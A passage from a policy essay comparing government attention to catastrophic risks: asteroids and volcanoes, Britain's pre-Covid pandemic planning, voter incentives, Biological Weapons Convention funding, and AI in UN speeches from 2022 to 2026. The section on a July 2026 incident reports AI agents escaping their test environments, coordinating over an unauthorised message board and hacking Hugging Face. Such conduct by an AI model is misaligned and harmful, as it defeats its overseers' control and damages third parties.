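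Volcanoes also have a responsible agency, the USGS, but its total budget is $1.4 billion, against NASA's $24.9 billion in 2024. The USGS may already devote a larger share of its budget to volcanoes (up to 4.5%) than NASA does to asteroids. A hazard's funding could therefore depend less on whether an agency is responsible for it than on how large that agency's budget is and what else the work is useful for.

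### Whether asteroids deserve the larger budget

Governments may be right to spend more on hazards they can address cheaply, even when others are more likely. NASA can largely finish its search for asteroids. The NEO Surveyor telescope, which has an estimated cost of $1.6 billion, should bring the search to 90% completion within 10 to 12 years of operation. Once astronomers know an object's orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century. Volcanoes need monitoring indefinitely, and monitoring doesn't prevent eruptions.

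This is a good defence of the telescope, but large eruptions are much likelier than impacts, which makes the telescope harder to justify over a volcano programme. Suppose an impact and an eruption would do equal harm, and the eruption is 200 times likelier. Halving the asteroid risk would then prevent as much expected harm as reducing the harm from eruptions by 0.25%. The search for smaller asteroids has benefits not counted here, but a volcano programme could still be as valuable if it reduced the harm from eruptions only slightly.

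Cassidy and Mani think governments could do a good deal about large eruptions. They want a satellite dedicated to monitoring volcanoes, more research to locate past eruptions, and studies of how to counter the particles that cause a volcanic winter, or even how to manipulate magma underground. Mani points out that deflecting an asteroid once seemed inconceivable too. This is a fair point, since governments can't know a problem is intractable if they have hardly paid anyone to study it.

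The proposed satellite could save many lives near a volcano by giving earlier warning, but it wouldn't save a harvest on another continent. Food plans would do more to reduce the global danger, and would also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Tampering with magma might conceivably trigger the eruption it was meant to prevent, which is the kind of trade-off between risks that Wiener warns about.

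Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that rates the existential potential of both asteroids and large volcanic eruptions as low. Magnitude 7 eruptions occur on average once every 625 years, so our species has lived through several hundred of them. The case for spending more on volcanoes therefore rests on the risk of global catastrophes short of extinction.

### The limits of two cases

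Asteroids get more money than large volcanic eruptions even though they are rarer, so rarity can't be enough to cause neglect. A lack of opponents can't be enough to secure funding either, because no one opposes spending on volcanoes and they get less. Both factors could still matter in combination with something else.

Asteroids are easier to measure than large eruptions, have a technical remedy and are handled by a richer agency. Each of these differences would lead governments to pay more attention to asteroids, so comparing the two hazards can't show which of the remaining explanations is right. The history of NASA's budget supports the agency explanation, but it covers only one agency in one country. People also often compare these two hazards because governments give them unequal attention, so the pair may exaggerate how much such factors matter in general.

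Solar storms would make a useful third case because scientists can measure them and NASA has a programme for them, but nobody can prevent them. NASA spent $40.5 million on space weather in 2024 and requested $54.9 million for 2026, while proposing to cut the rest of its research on the Sun roughly in half. This suggests that a hazard can attract funding even if nobody can prevent it. But small solar storms regularly disrupt satellites and radio, so space weather, unlike kilometre-wide asteroids or magnitude 7 eruptions, also has paying users and many recent examples.

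## Pandemic and biological weapons budgets

Pandemics have most of the advantages in attracting government attention that large volcanic eruptions lack. People remember recent ones, every government has a health ministry, and vaccines, testing and isolation can all reduce the harm. British officials ranked an influenza pandemic as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. If governments still prepared badly, the cause wasn't ignorance of the risk or the lack of a responsible department.

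### Britain's plans before Covid-19

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) examined Britain's preparations for a pandemic using more than 200 witness statements. It was produced by the public inquiry into Covid-19, which is chaired by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, and can compel officials to testify and hand over documents.

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a senior official's briefing put the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic at 3%, with 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. Officials had a separate scenario for new diseases other than influenza, and its 2019 version assumed 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 for influenza. The health department had modelled this scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003 without becoming a pandemic. It therefore planned as if the next such disease would also be fairly hard to catch.

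Covid-19 later killed more than 225,000 people in the UK. That is over a thousand times the toll in the second scenario but about a quarter of the toll in the first, so the pandemic was well within the size Britain was supposed to be ready for.

The UK government's influenza plans dealt mainly with coping with mass illness and death rather than stopping the disease from spreading. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. According to Hilton, that strategy discussed closing schools and isolating the sick but not lockdowns. Official risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett's inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim plans from two public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

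In October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Its organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, apparently without mentioning that conclusion, and set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to complete the resulting work by early 2018.

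The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019 because the government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, during the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Yellowhammer only partly explains the delay. In August 2017 the head of the government's emergency planning team was already complaining that the health department had committed too few resources, and Hallett concluded that the work would have been late even without Yellowhammer. Hancock found the board's existence reassuring.

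The shortage was often of officials' time and ministers' attention rather than money, which is closer to Herbert Simon's account of scarcity than to a budget dispute. A system for testing and tracing millions of people would have been expensive, but updating the 2011 strategy would not, and officials hadn't done that by 2020. In Wales, officials seem to have thought they should wait for the update before doing their own work.

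Hindsight makes the record look worse. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses said that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed. In early 2019 a no-deal Brexit could happen on a known date, while an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of starting that year. Moving staff for a few months was defensible, but leaving most of the work unfinished more than three years after the exercise is much harder to defend.

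Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published action plan after each one. The action plan matters more, because Britain had held many exercises before 2020.

### Focusing events and the cycle of alarm and neglect

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of the focusing event in the 1990s. He defined it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Officials therefore can't keep it quiet, and people who already wanted a change in policy can use it. But the event does little unless somebody is organised and ready with a proposal.

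Pandemics only partly fit this definition. Covid-19 spread over weeks and affected everyone. HIV has killed more than 40 million people, but it did so over four decades, and no single day could count as the event.

A disaster elsewhere may not be enough to change policy. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan used what it had learned from SARS to find and quarantine people exposed to Covid-19 within days. Britain had four cases of SARS and five of MERS, and built no system for mass testing or mass quarantine. Its health department had begun to study East Asian quarantine methods, but paused the work to save staff time.

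A mild pandemic can make a country less careful. The 2009 swine flu pandemic did less damage in Britain than a typical influenza season. In Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 pandemic flu exercise, participants relied on memories of the 2009 response instead of the written plans.

Some of the officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected reform only after a disaster. Hilton adds that such reform may not last, because governments prepare heavily for the kind of disaster that has just happened and then let the investment fall. World Bank and health officials often call this the cycle of panic and neglect.

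American spending has followed the cycle closely. The main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies was about $940 million in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. By 2020 it had fallen to $675 million, half its 2002 value after inflation. In March 2020 Congress passed its first emergency law for Covid-19, worth $8.3 billion, and it later approved trillions of dollars more. The preparedness grant rose only to $735 million by 2024, which was about 10% less than in 2020 after inflation, even though Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans by then.

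In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and biological threats, but Congress didn't provide it. The request is evidence of the administration's stated concern, while the amount Congress approved is better evidence of what Congress would pay for.

### Whether voters reward preparation

Elections might explain why the money fades. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results with disaster damage and federal disaster spending in almost every American county. They covered the five elections from 1988 to 2004 and counted two kinds of spending. Relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, came after a disaster. Preparedness, such as flood defences, came before one. In simplified form, they estimated

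incumbent party's vote share = β₁(damage) + β₂(relief) + β₃(preparedness) + β₄(previous vote share) + county effect + year effect + error

The study measured damage and spending per person over the three years before each election, on a logarithmic scale. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as location on a flood plain, and the year effect removes national trends. The equation therefore tests whether a county that received more money than usual also voted more than usual for the president's party.

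Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what voters were losing. In counties that had received 1% more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles, damage was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, counting the three years before each election, so an extra 1% of preparedness spending saved about $49.4 million. That 1% cost $6.7 million, giving a return of about $7.37 per dollar in one cycle. Because flood defences last longer than one cycle, Healy and Malhotra put the total value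 of a dollar of preparedness at about $15, allowing for annual interest of 4% and annual wear of 6%.

The $15 figure is uncertain. The standard error on the 0.105 estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the return in one cycle, and so about $3 to $27 in total. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments presumably start with the most useful projects. Even the bottom of the range would justify more spending, as long as the next projects were not much worse than the existing ones.

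The results only partly support the title's description of voters as "myopic", or thinking only about the short term. Voters responded about as strongly to relief given over the whole three years as to relief given in the last year alone. They also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

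Voters may therefore care less about timing than about whether they receive a cheque. Healy and Malhotra couldn't determine whether this is true, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

Disasters can change voters' priorities for a while. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Experts had been warning about the state's levees before the storm. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection and levees as the top rebuilding concern. The questions differed, but such a large fall probably reflects a real change.

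*Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) argues that voters care about preparedness. In its national survey experiment, the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Legislators typically assume that the public prefers relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

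Both studies could be right. A survey respondent can easily favour flood defences, but a voter who rewards the president for them has to notice them, credit the president and let this outweigh other issues. Telling legislators what the public wants might be enough to increase spending if they have simply misjudged it, but if voters approve of preparation and never notice it, politicians will have to make it visible. Healy and Malhotra describe Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Relative to the previous election, the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in those communities than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the communities could explain this.

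None of these data concern pandemics. The incentive to prepare for pandemics is probably even weaker, because voters can see a levee but can't see a spare laboratory or an updated plan until there is an outbreak.

### Paying for protection abroad

Voters in one country have even less reason to reward spending in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar spent on detecting diseases in a poor country saves the world $10, and that each country's share of the savings matches its share of the world economy. A country with 25% of the world economy gets back $2.50 and might pay alone. A country with 3% gets back only 30 cents, so it does better to benefit from what others fund, which economists call free-riding.

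Reporting an outbreak creates a similar problem. Hallett notes that the reporting country risks economic damage and stigma, while everyone else benefits from the warning.

In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide and require $10.5 billion a year in extra international funding. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank that year to help poorer countries prepare, and donors gave it about $2 billion in starting capital. The United States and the European Union were the largest early donors, as one would expect from the free-riding argument. By early 2025 the Fund had awarded grants worth $885 million, about 8% of the estimated extra international funding needed for a single year.

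The comparison is a little unfair to donors, because the Fund is only one way to pay for preparedness. The WHO and the World Bank also had an interest in a high estimate, since they would help manage the money. But the grants would come close to the actual need only if the estimate were many times too high.

In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. The United States, which had announced in January that it would leave the World Health Organization, did not take part in the vote. The agreement covers prevention, research and the supply of medical products, and sets up a mechanism to coordinate funding, but it doesn't oblige any government to pay a particular sum.

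Negotiators left the hardest part of the deal to an annex. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get access to the resulting products. Manufacturers that joined would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, at least half of that as a donation. The Assembly asked for a finished annex by its session in May 2026. The 2025 vote committed governments to very little, because states can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

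The same Assembly made a costlier decision, raising members' compulsory contributions to the WHO by 20%. But it approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed, mainly because other funding was disappearing. Governments' concern for global health would therefore appear to have risen if measured by dues but fallen if measured by the total budget.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

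The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. In 2020 Toby Ord pointed out that it had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Ord put the budget at $1.4 million a year. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* repeats the McDonald's comparison.

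The staff of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has hardly grown. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five members of the unit and an intern as the secretariat for that December's meeting. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff, but it also carries out inspections, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying that members comply.

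The sums are too small for free-riding to be a good explanation. Divided equally among more than 180 members, $1.4 million comes to less than $8,000 each. Even a state that paid a fifth of the total would owe only $280,000, and no finance ministry would risk a biological attack to save that much. Some members do pay late. CBW Events (2024), which reports on the Convention's meetings, notes that a reserve fund created in 2018 reduced the resulting financial problems but did not end them. Late payment of such small bills suggests low priority more than a deliberate attempt to let others pay.

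Free-riding may be a bigger problem with inspections than with money. Every state would benefit from knowing that the others had no weapons programme, but each might prefer to keep its own laboratories closed to inspectors. Talks on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, and members didn't formally return to the subject until they set up a working group in 2022. The group's mandate also covers "organizational, institutional and financial arrangements" (United Nations, 2025).

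The Convention's need for consensus is another obstacle, because one member can keep the others from spending more, however worried they are. The December 2025 meeting was scheduled to last three days, but it opened and closed on the first day after Russia raised procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Shortly before the meeting, CBW Events (2025) noted that members had not properly discussed the budget or the support unit's annual report since 2022.

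CBW Events (2026) reported that in February 2026 the working group agreed on a paragraph expanding the support unit's role but left blanks for the number of new staff. Delegates left the blanks because they couldn't know how many people the unit would need until they had finished the text. The number they fill in will determine how much members have to pay.

By late August, 93.5% of the draft was marked green (agreed) or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

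The Convention has a tiny budget, but CBW Events (2026) argues that it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. A ban can discourage governments even if it has few staff to support it, although the difficulty of using such weapons probably also limited their spread. The lack of staff matters more if a state is cheating, because nobody at the Convention has the job of detecting it.

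### How budget figures mislead

Researchers measuring preparation have to separate emergency money from routine spending, because the first can hide how low the second is. Spread over five years, the first American Covid-19 law would add about $1.7 billion a year to a preparedness grant of roughly $0.7 billion a year. The United States would then seem to have spent more than three times its routine amount, although most of the money arrived after the virus.

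Many budget items also serve several purposes. After the September 11 attacks, the federal government greatly increased its grants to fire departments, mainly to prepare for terrorism. Healy and Malhotra weren't sure whether to count these as preparation for natural disasters, since a fire engine is useful in both. The choice reverses the trend:

| Federal preparedness spending per person | Before the 2000 election | Before the 2004 election | Change |
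|---|---|---|---|
| Without the firefighter grants | $1.59 | $0.53 | Down 67% |
| With the firefighter grants | $1.75 | $3.55 | Up 103% |

The figures cover the three budget years before each election, in 2008 dollars. Including the grants hardly changed Healy and Malhotra's findings about voters, but it could reverse the conclusions of a study of the government's concern about natural disasters.

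Yellowhammer is a British example of work that affected pandemic preparedness but would not have appeared in any pandemic budget. It took staff away from pandemic planning, but it also increased stocks of critical medicines, and the government recruited about 15,000 people for it, whom ministers said they could redeploy when Covid-19 arrived.

Spending on one risk can also be spread across many budgets. The Convention's budget, for example, excludes projects that individual states fund. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in Africa and the Asia-Pacific* records a grant of 4.5 million Canadian dollars from March 2026 to March 2029. That is roughly 1 million US dollars a year, or about three-quarters of the budget that Ord compared with a restaurant's. In 2025 Canada insisted that a new fund to help members carry out the Convention should rely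 on voluntary donations, while South Africa said that its financial rules made compulsory contributions easier to pay (CBW Events, 2025). The grant suggests that Canada was not simply trying to avoid paying, and may have wanted to keep control over how its money was spent.

A government may also transfer money years after pledging it, and the project that receives it from a fund may take several more years to spend it. The Pandemic Fund's $2 billion in starting capital and its $885 million in grants are amounts at different stages of this process, and neither is the amount that had reached laboratories and clinics. The Fund has also said that its grants brought in about $6 billion from other sources. Some of that money might have gone to the same health systems anyway, so adding it to the grants could exaggerate the Fund's effect.

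Finally, budgets rarely record how officials use their time. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's year without a meeting would barely show in Britain's accounts, since officials drew the same salaries whether they were planning for a pandemic or for a no-deal Brexit. Minutes and lists of unfinished tasks are better evidence of such neglect, but in Britain many of them became public only through a public inquiry.

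## Artificial intelligence in speeches to the United Nations, 2022 to 2026

Speeches are easier to compare than budgets because nearly every government gives one each year at the United Nations General Assembly. About two-thirds of the speakers raised artificial intelligence in September 2026, compared with only five delegations in 2022.

### The General Debate as a source of data

The General Debate takes place each September at the start of the UN General Assembly's session. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers say what matters most to their governments. In 2025, 189 of the 193 member states spoke, according to Global Issues' *‘Hot debates about hot topics’, a strength not a weakness* (2025). The only other speakers were Palestine, the Holy See, the European Union, the Secretary-General and the Assembly's president.

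Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding state preferences with text as data*, collected 7,314 UN General Debate speeches from 1970 to 2014 and argued that researchers should use them to study what governments want. All states have an equal chance to speak, and every speech has an official English text. No decision depends on a speech, so a government has less reason to please its donors or allies than when it votes on a resolution. A spokesperson for Germany's UN mission called the speeches "the most sovereign thing" a country does as a member. *Words to unite nations* (2024) extended the collection back to 1946, which now holds more than 10,000 speeches from 202 countries. Anyone can search them by word, country or year on the United Nations General Debate Corpus website, *UN Speeches*.

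Governments still use the speeches strategically. In 2012 President Obama told the Assembly that the United States would do what it must to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and a year later he offered diplomacy. Baturo and colleagues point out that the two countries were holding secret talks, which nobody could have learned from the speeches.

The average speech also shrank from about 8,200 words in 1970 to about 1,450 in 2014. A passing mention therefore takes up a larger share of a speech than it used to, which affects comparisons over decades but probably not over four years.

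### From five delegations to 128

Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said when he closed the 2026 debate that 128 delegations had raised artificial intelligence, more than had discussed climate change or human rights (Global Issues, *The Takeaway Day 6*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) compares this with a total of 194 statements, which gives artificial intelligence a breadth of 66%.

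Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in 2023 that when he raised artificial intelligence there in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) found that 39 speeches mentioned it in 2023.

| Year | Speakers who raised artificial intelligence | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3, including Guterres | Guterres |
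| 2022 | 5 | Rahman |
| 2023 | 39 | Digital Watch Observatory |
| 2026 | 128 | Rahman |

Rahman and Guterres didn't explain how they counted. If they used a stricter rule for 2022 than for 2023, their figures exaggerate the increase between those years. The Digital Watch Observatory also reported a sharp rise from 2022 to 2023, so the direction is not in doubt.

Counting speakers can make a subject seem more prominent than it is. In 2023, 94 speakers covered digital topics, including artificial intelligence, but these topics made up only 2.51% of all words. If the speeches were about as long as those of 2013 and 2014, that is an average of roughly 75 to 120 words for each of the 94. Many must have said less, because the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, spent most of his speech on artificial intelligence. Canada's ambassador only mentioned it in a list of Canadians' worries.

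### Mentions of the technology and mentions of catastrophe

Few of the 39 speeches that raised artificial intelligence in 2023 warned of a catastrophe. Digital Watch Observatory's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) sorted the speakers' points by theme and put only four countries under the heading "Existential threat?": Israel, Malta, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and the United Kingdom. It listed 16 countries as calling for international cooperation on the technology.

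Even the count of four is debatable. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned that machines might one day control humans, and Dowden quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Saint Vincent complained that the world was doing little about existential threats from nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence. But Malta's prime minister mentioned the fear of machines taking over only to dismiss it, blaming "deluded media headlines". Prince Albert of Monaco called artificial intelligence an existential threat, yet the Observatory listed Monaco only under other headings, such as cyberattacks and weapons, which were the dangers he went on to describe. Replacing Malta with Monaco would leave the total at four.

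Speakers also use the word "existential" loosely. Shortly before the 2026 debate, Guterres named runaway artificial intelligence, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. Inequality does great harm, but it would be an existential risk in Bostrom's or Ord's sense only if it led to something far worse.

Rahman's total of 128 speeches doesn't distinguish between mentions of the technology and warnings about it. At the 2023 ratio, about 13 of them would have dealt with an existential threat, though the real number was probably higher, given the events of that summer. Rahman said that questions of control were prominent, but this could refer to whether people can keep control of the machines or to which countries and companies own them. In his summary, he warned of a few countries and companies controlling the technology.

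Some mentions of artificial intelligence in the 2025 speeches expressed no concern about the technology. Digital Watch Observatory's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* (2025) used an AI system to extract 1,281 arguments from that year's debate, of which 297 (23%) concerned artificial intelligence or other digital issues. The figure of 297 is rough, since the list attributes an identically worded argument to both Costa Rica and Latvia. In the debate, Guyana announced a data centre, Estonia described a programme for schools, and Israel offered its technology to Arab countries that cooperated with it. The United States proposed using artificial intelligence to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. All four statements would add to a count of mentions.

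### Why the number rose

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon offered one explanation of how issues reach the top of an agenda. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials see a crisis or new figures and conclude that something needs fixing. In the proposal stream, specialists work out solutions, often years before anybody asks for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of leadership and shifts in public mood. A new policy becomes likely when the three come together, usually briefly and with the help of an advocate who has been waiting for the chance.

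The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the problem stream by showing millions of people what the technology could do. The Digital Watch Observatory regards it as the main cause of the public interest behind the 2023 rise. Guterres then set up an advisory body, and in September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised a scientific panel on artificial intelligence and a regular dialogue between governments. The Assembly established both on 26 August 2025, according to UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want*.

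Governments also had political reasons to talk about AI. In 2023 Dowden was promoting an AI safety summit that Britain would host that November, Spain offered to house a future international agency, and South Korea planned a global forum. Several developing countries wanted a fair share of the technology.

Kingdon's theory explains the scientific panel better than it explains the speeches. To create the panel, member states needed an agreed proposal and enough votes, so all three streams mattered. But a president can mention artificial intelligence without proposing anything. Some may have mentioned it mainly because other leaders had and leaving it out would have seemed out of date.

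The early figures barely moved between 2017 and 2022, then rose almost eightfold in a year. This also fits the pattern of long stability broken by sudden change that Baumgartner and Jones described in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They argued that such breaks often come when people start to see an issue differently and new institutions take it up. Both happened here, as AI went from a specialist subject to a familiar product and the General Assembly and the Security Council took it up.

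It is unclear whether the later rise from 39 to 128 speakers came from steady growth of about 30 a year or from a second jump in 2026. There is some evidence of attention in between. According to Just Security, artificial intelligence was a key topic in 2024, although wars, humanitarian emergencies, climate change and development dominated the week. Searching each year's speeches with the same rule would show which happened. Speeches are also much easier to change than budgets, so a jump in mentions is weak evidence that policy will jump too.

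### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes AI's prominence in that September's debate to such incidents and to warnings from company insiders.

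The incident can't explain the whole rise, since 39 speakers had raised the subject three years earlier. Diplomats had also encountered the idea of losing control before the incident. Guterres named artificial intelligence as an existential threat in 2024, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79*. The Security Council held an open debate on the technology in September 2025, which Klare describes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed loss of human control among the dangers at that debate, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

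More probably, the incident changed what leaders said about artificial intelligence, and it may have persuaded some to mention the subject who would otherwise have ignored it. A warning about agents escaping human control is easier to take seriously once some have done so. The incident was also well timed as a focusing event, because the UN's new scientific panel published a brief on it just as the Assembly's debate opened. In 2022 the UN had no such panel to investigate an incident like this. Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the brief warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

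### "Super intelligence" and the limits of word counts

President Trump gave a speech in 2026 that almost any automatic count would get wrong. He said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence, and that the technology would from then on be officially called "super intelligence". He also mocked people who say that AI will "kill us all", comparing them to people who warn about climate change. Borenstein noted that the world leaders who spoke after Trump still said "artificial intelligence".

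A search for "artificial intelligence" would find this speech only because Trump used the old name while replacing it. If American officials adopt the new name, the same search could show their interest falling even if they talk about the technology as much as ever. Adding "superintelligence" to the search would fix this, but many writers use that word for systems far more capable than humans, so a researcher might treat it as a sign of concern about extreme risks. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, used it this way when describing world leaders' calls to rein in a "superintelligence race". A search for "artificial intelligence" near words such as "kill" would also count Trump's speech as a warning.

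The speech is still evidence of attention, since the president chose to spend part of it on the subject, but not of concern about catastrophe. To measure concern, a researcher has to read each passage and record whether the speaker fears a catastrophe, rejects that fear or is talking about something else. With 194 speeches a year, two people could do this in a few weeks and compare their results.

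### Whether attention to one risk displaces others

In 2023 the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that artificial intelligence got little attention because the climate crisis was using up all the oxygen. In 2026 more delegations raised artificial intelligence than climate change. Some psychologists say that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one danger falls when concern about another rises. Elke Weber, who studies how people judge risks, applied the idea to climate change.

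Rahman's figures are consistent with artificial intelligence displacing climate change but don't show it, because a delegation can raise both subjects. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world’s top 3 universal concerns* reports that in 2023 climate, development and peace were the leading themes across all regions, while artificial intelligence stood out only among Western countries. To show displacement, a researcher would first need to know whether fewer delegations discussed climate change in 2026 than before, or whether they discussed it more briefly. Even then, wars or a change of government might explain the decline.

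A better test would compare governments that took up artificial intelligence with those that didn't. In an invented example, climate change falls from 10% to 7% of speeches in the first group and from 10% to 8% in the second. Artificial intelligence could then account for only about one percentage point of the first group's drop, because the other two points would have been lost anyway.

Critics of extinction warnings make the related charge that these warnings distract from harms AI is already causing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy discussions while promoting self-regulation, companies steering public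 debate towards future risks, and politicians focusing their bills on future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

The paper found no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Many academics and civil society figures, as well as executives, signed the best-known warning about extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extreme risks from AI. The lack of evidence that warnings cause distraction does not show that they cause none.

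Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using experiments that showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The 2023 speeches also give the critics little support, because too few dealt with extinction to have crowded out much else.

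These findings cover what people worry about and talk about, but one issue more plausibly displaces another when both need officials' time. Britain, for example, moved its pandemic planners to work on Brexit. A ministry with three AI specialists may have to choose between drafting rules on biased hiring software and planning for a loss of control over AI, even if its minister worries about both.

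### What African governments say

African countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's members, and for many of their governments economic growth is the main concern competing with AI risks. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, as well as AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They rated each government's emphasis on development and on safety.

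All 14 strategies scored high on development. On safety, only Morocco and Nigeria scored high, and six countries scored low. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about what they call structural risks, which include a few companies or states gaining too much power and advanced systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. A high safety score therefore doesn't mean a government is worried about an existential risk.

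Nine of the countries and the African Union have ratings for both their strategies and their public statements:

| Safety emphasis | In the strategy | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Kenya, African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
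| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |

Four of the ten governments emphasized safety more in their strategies than in their statements, and only South Africa did the reverse. Ethiopia has the largest difference. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. A study based only on speeches would therefore underestimate the stated concern of several governments. The strategies may overstate their actual concern, though, because governments often promise more in such documents than they can carry out.

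A shortage of money is an obvious explanation for the focus on growth. A government that can't supply reliable electricity has good reason to put a speculative danger second. Iluobe and Selvan partly accept this but point out that harms such as disinformation and surveillance are already happening. They add that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing laws, while structural risks are harder to turn into specific policy. This is similar to the measurability explanation for asteroids.

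The ratings depend on the two researchers' judgement, and the statements come only from occasions where AI was the main subject. The countries covered are also among the most active in Africa, where most states have no AI strategy. If other African governments have similar priorities, many of the 128 delegations in 2026 probably spoke mainly about access and growth.

### What followed the speeches

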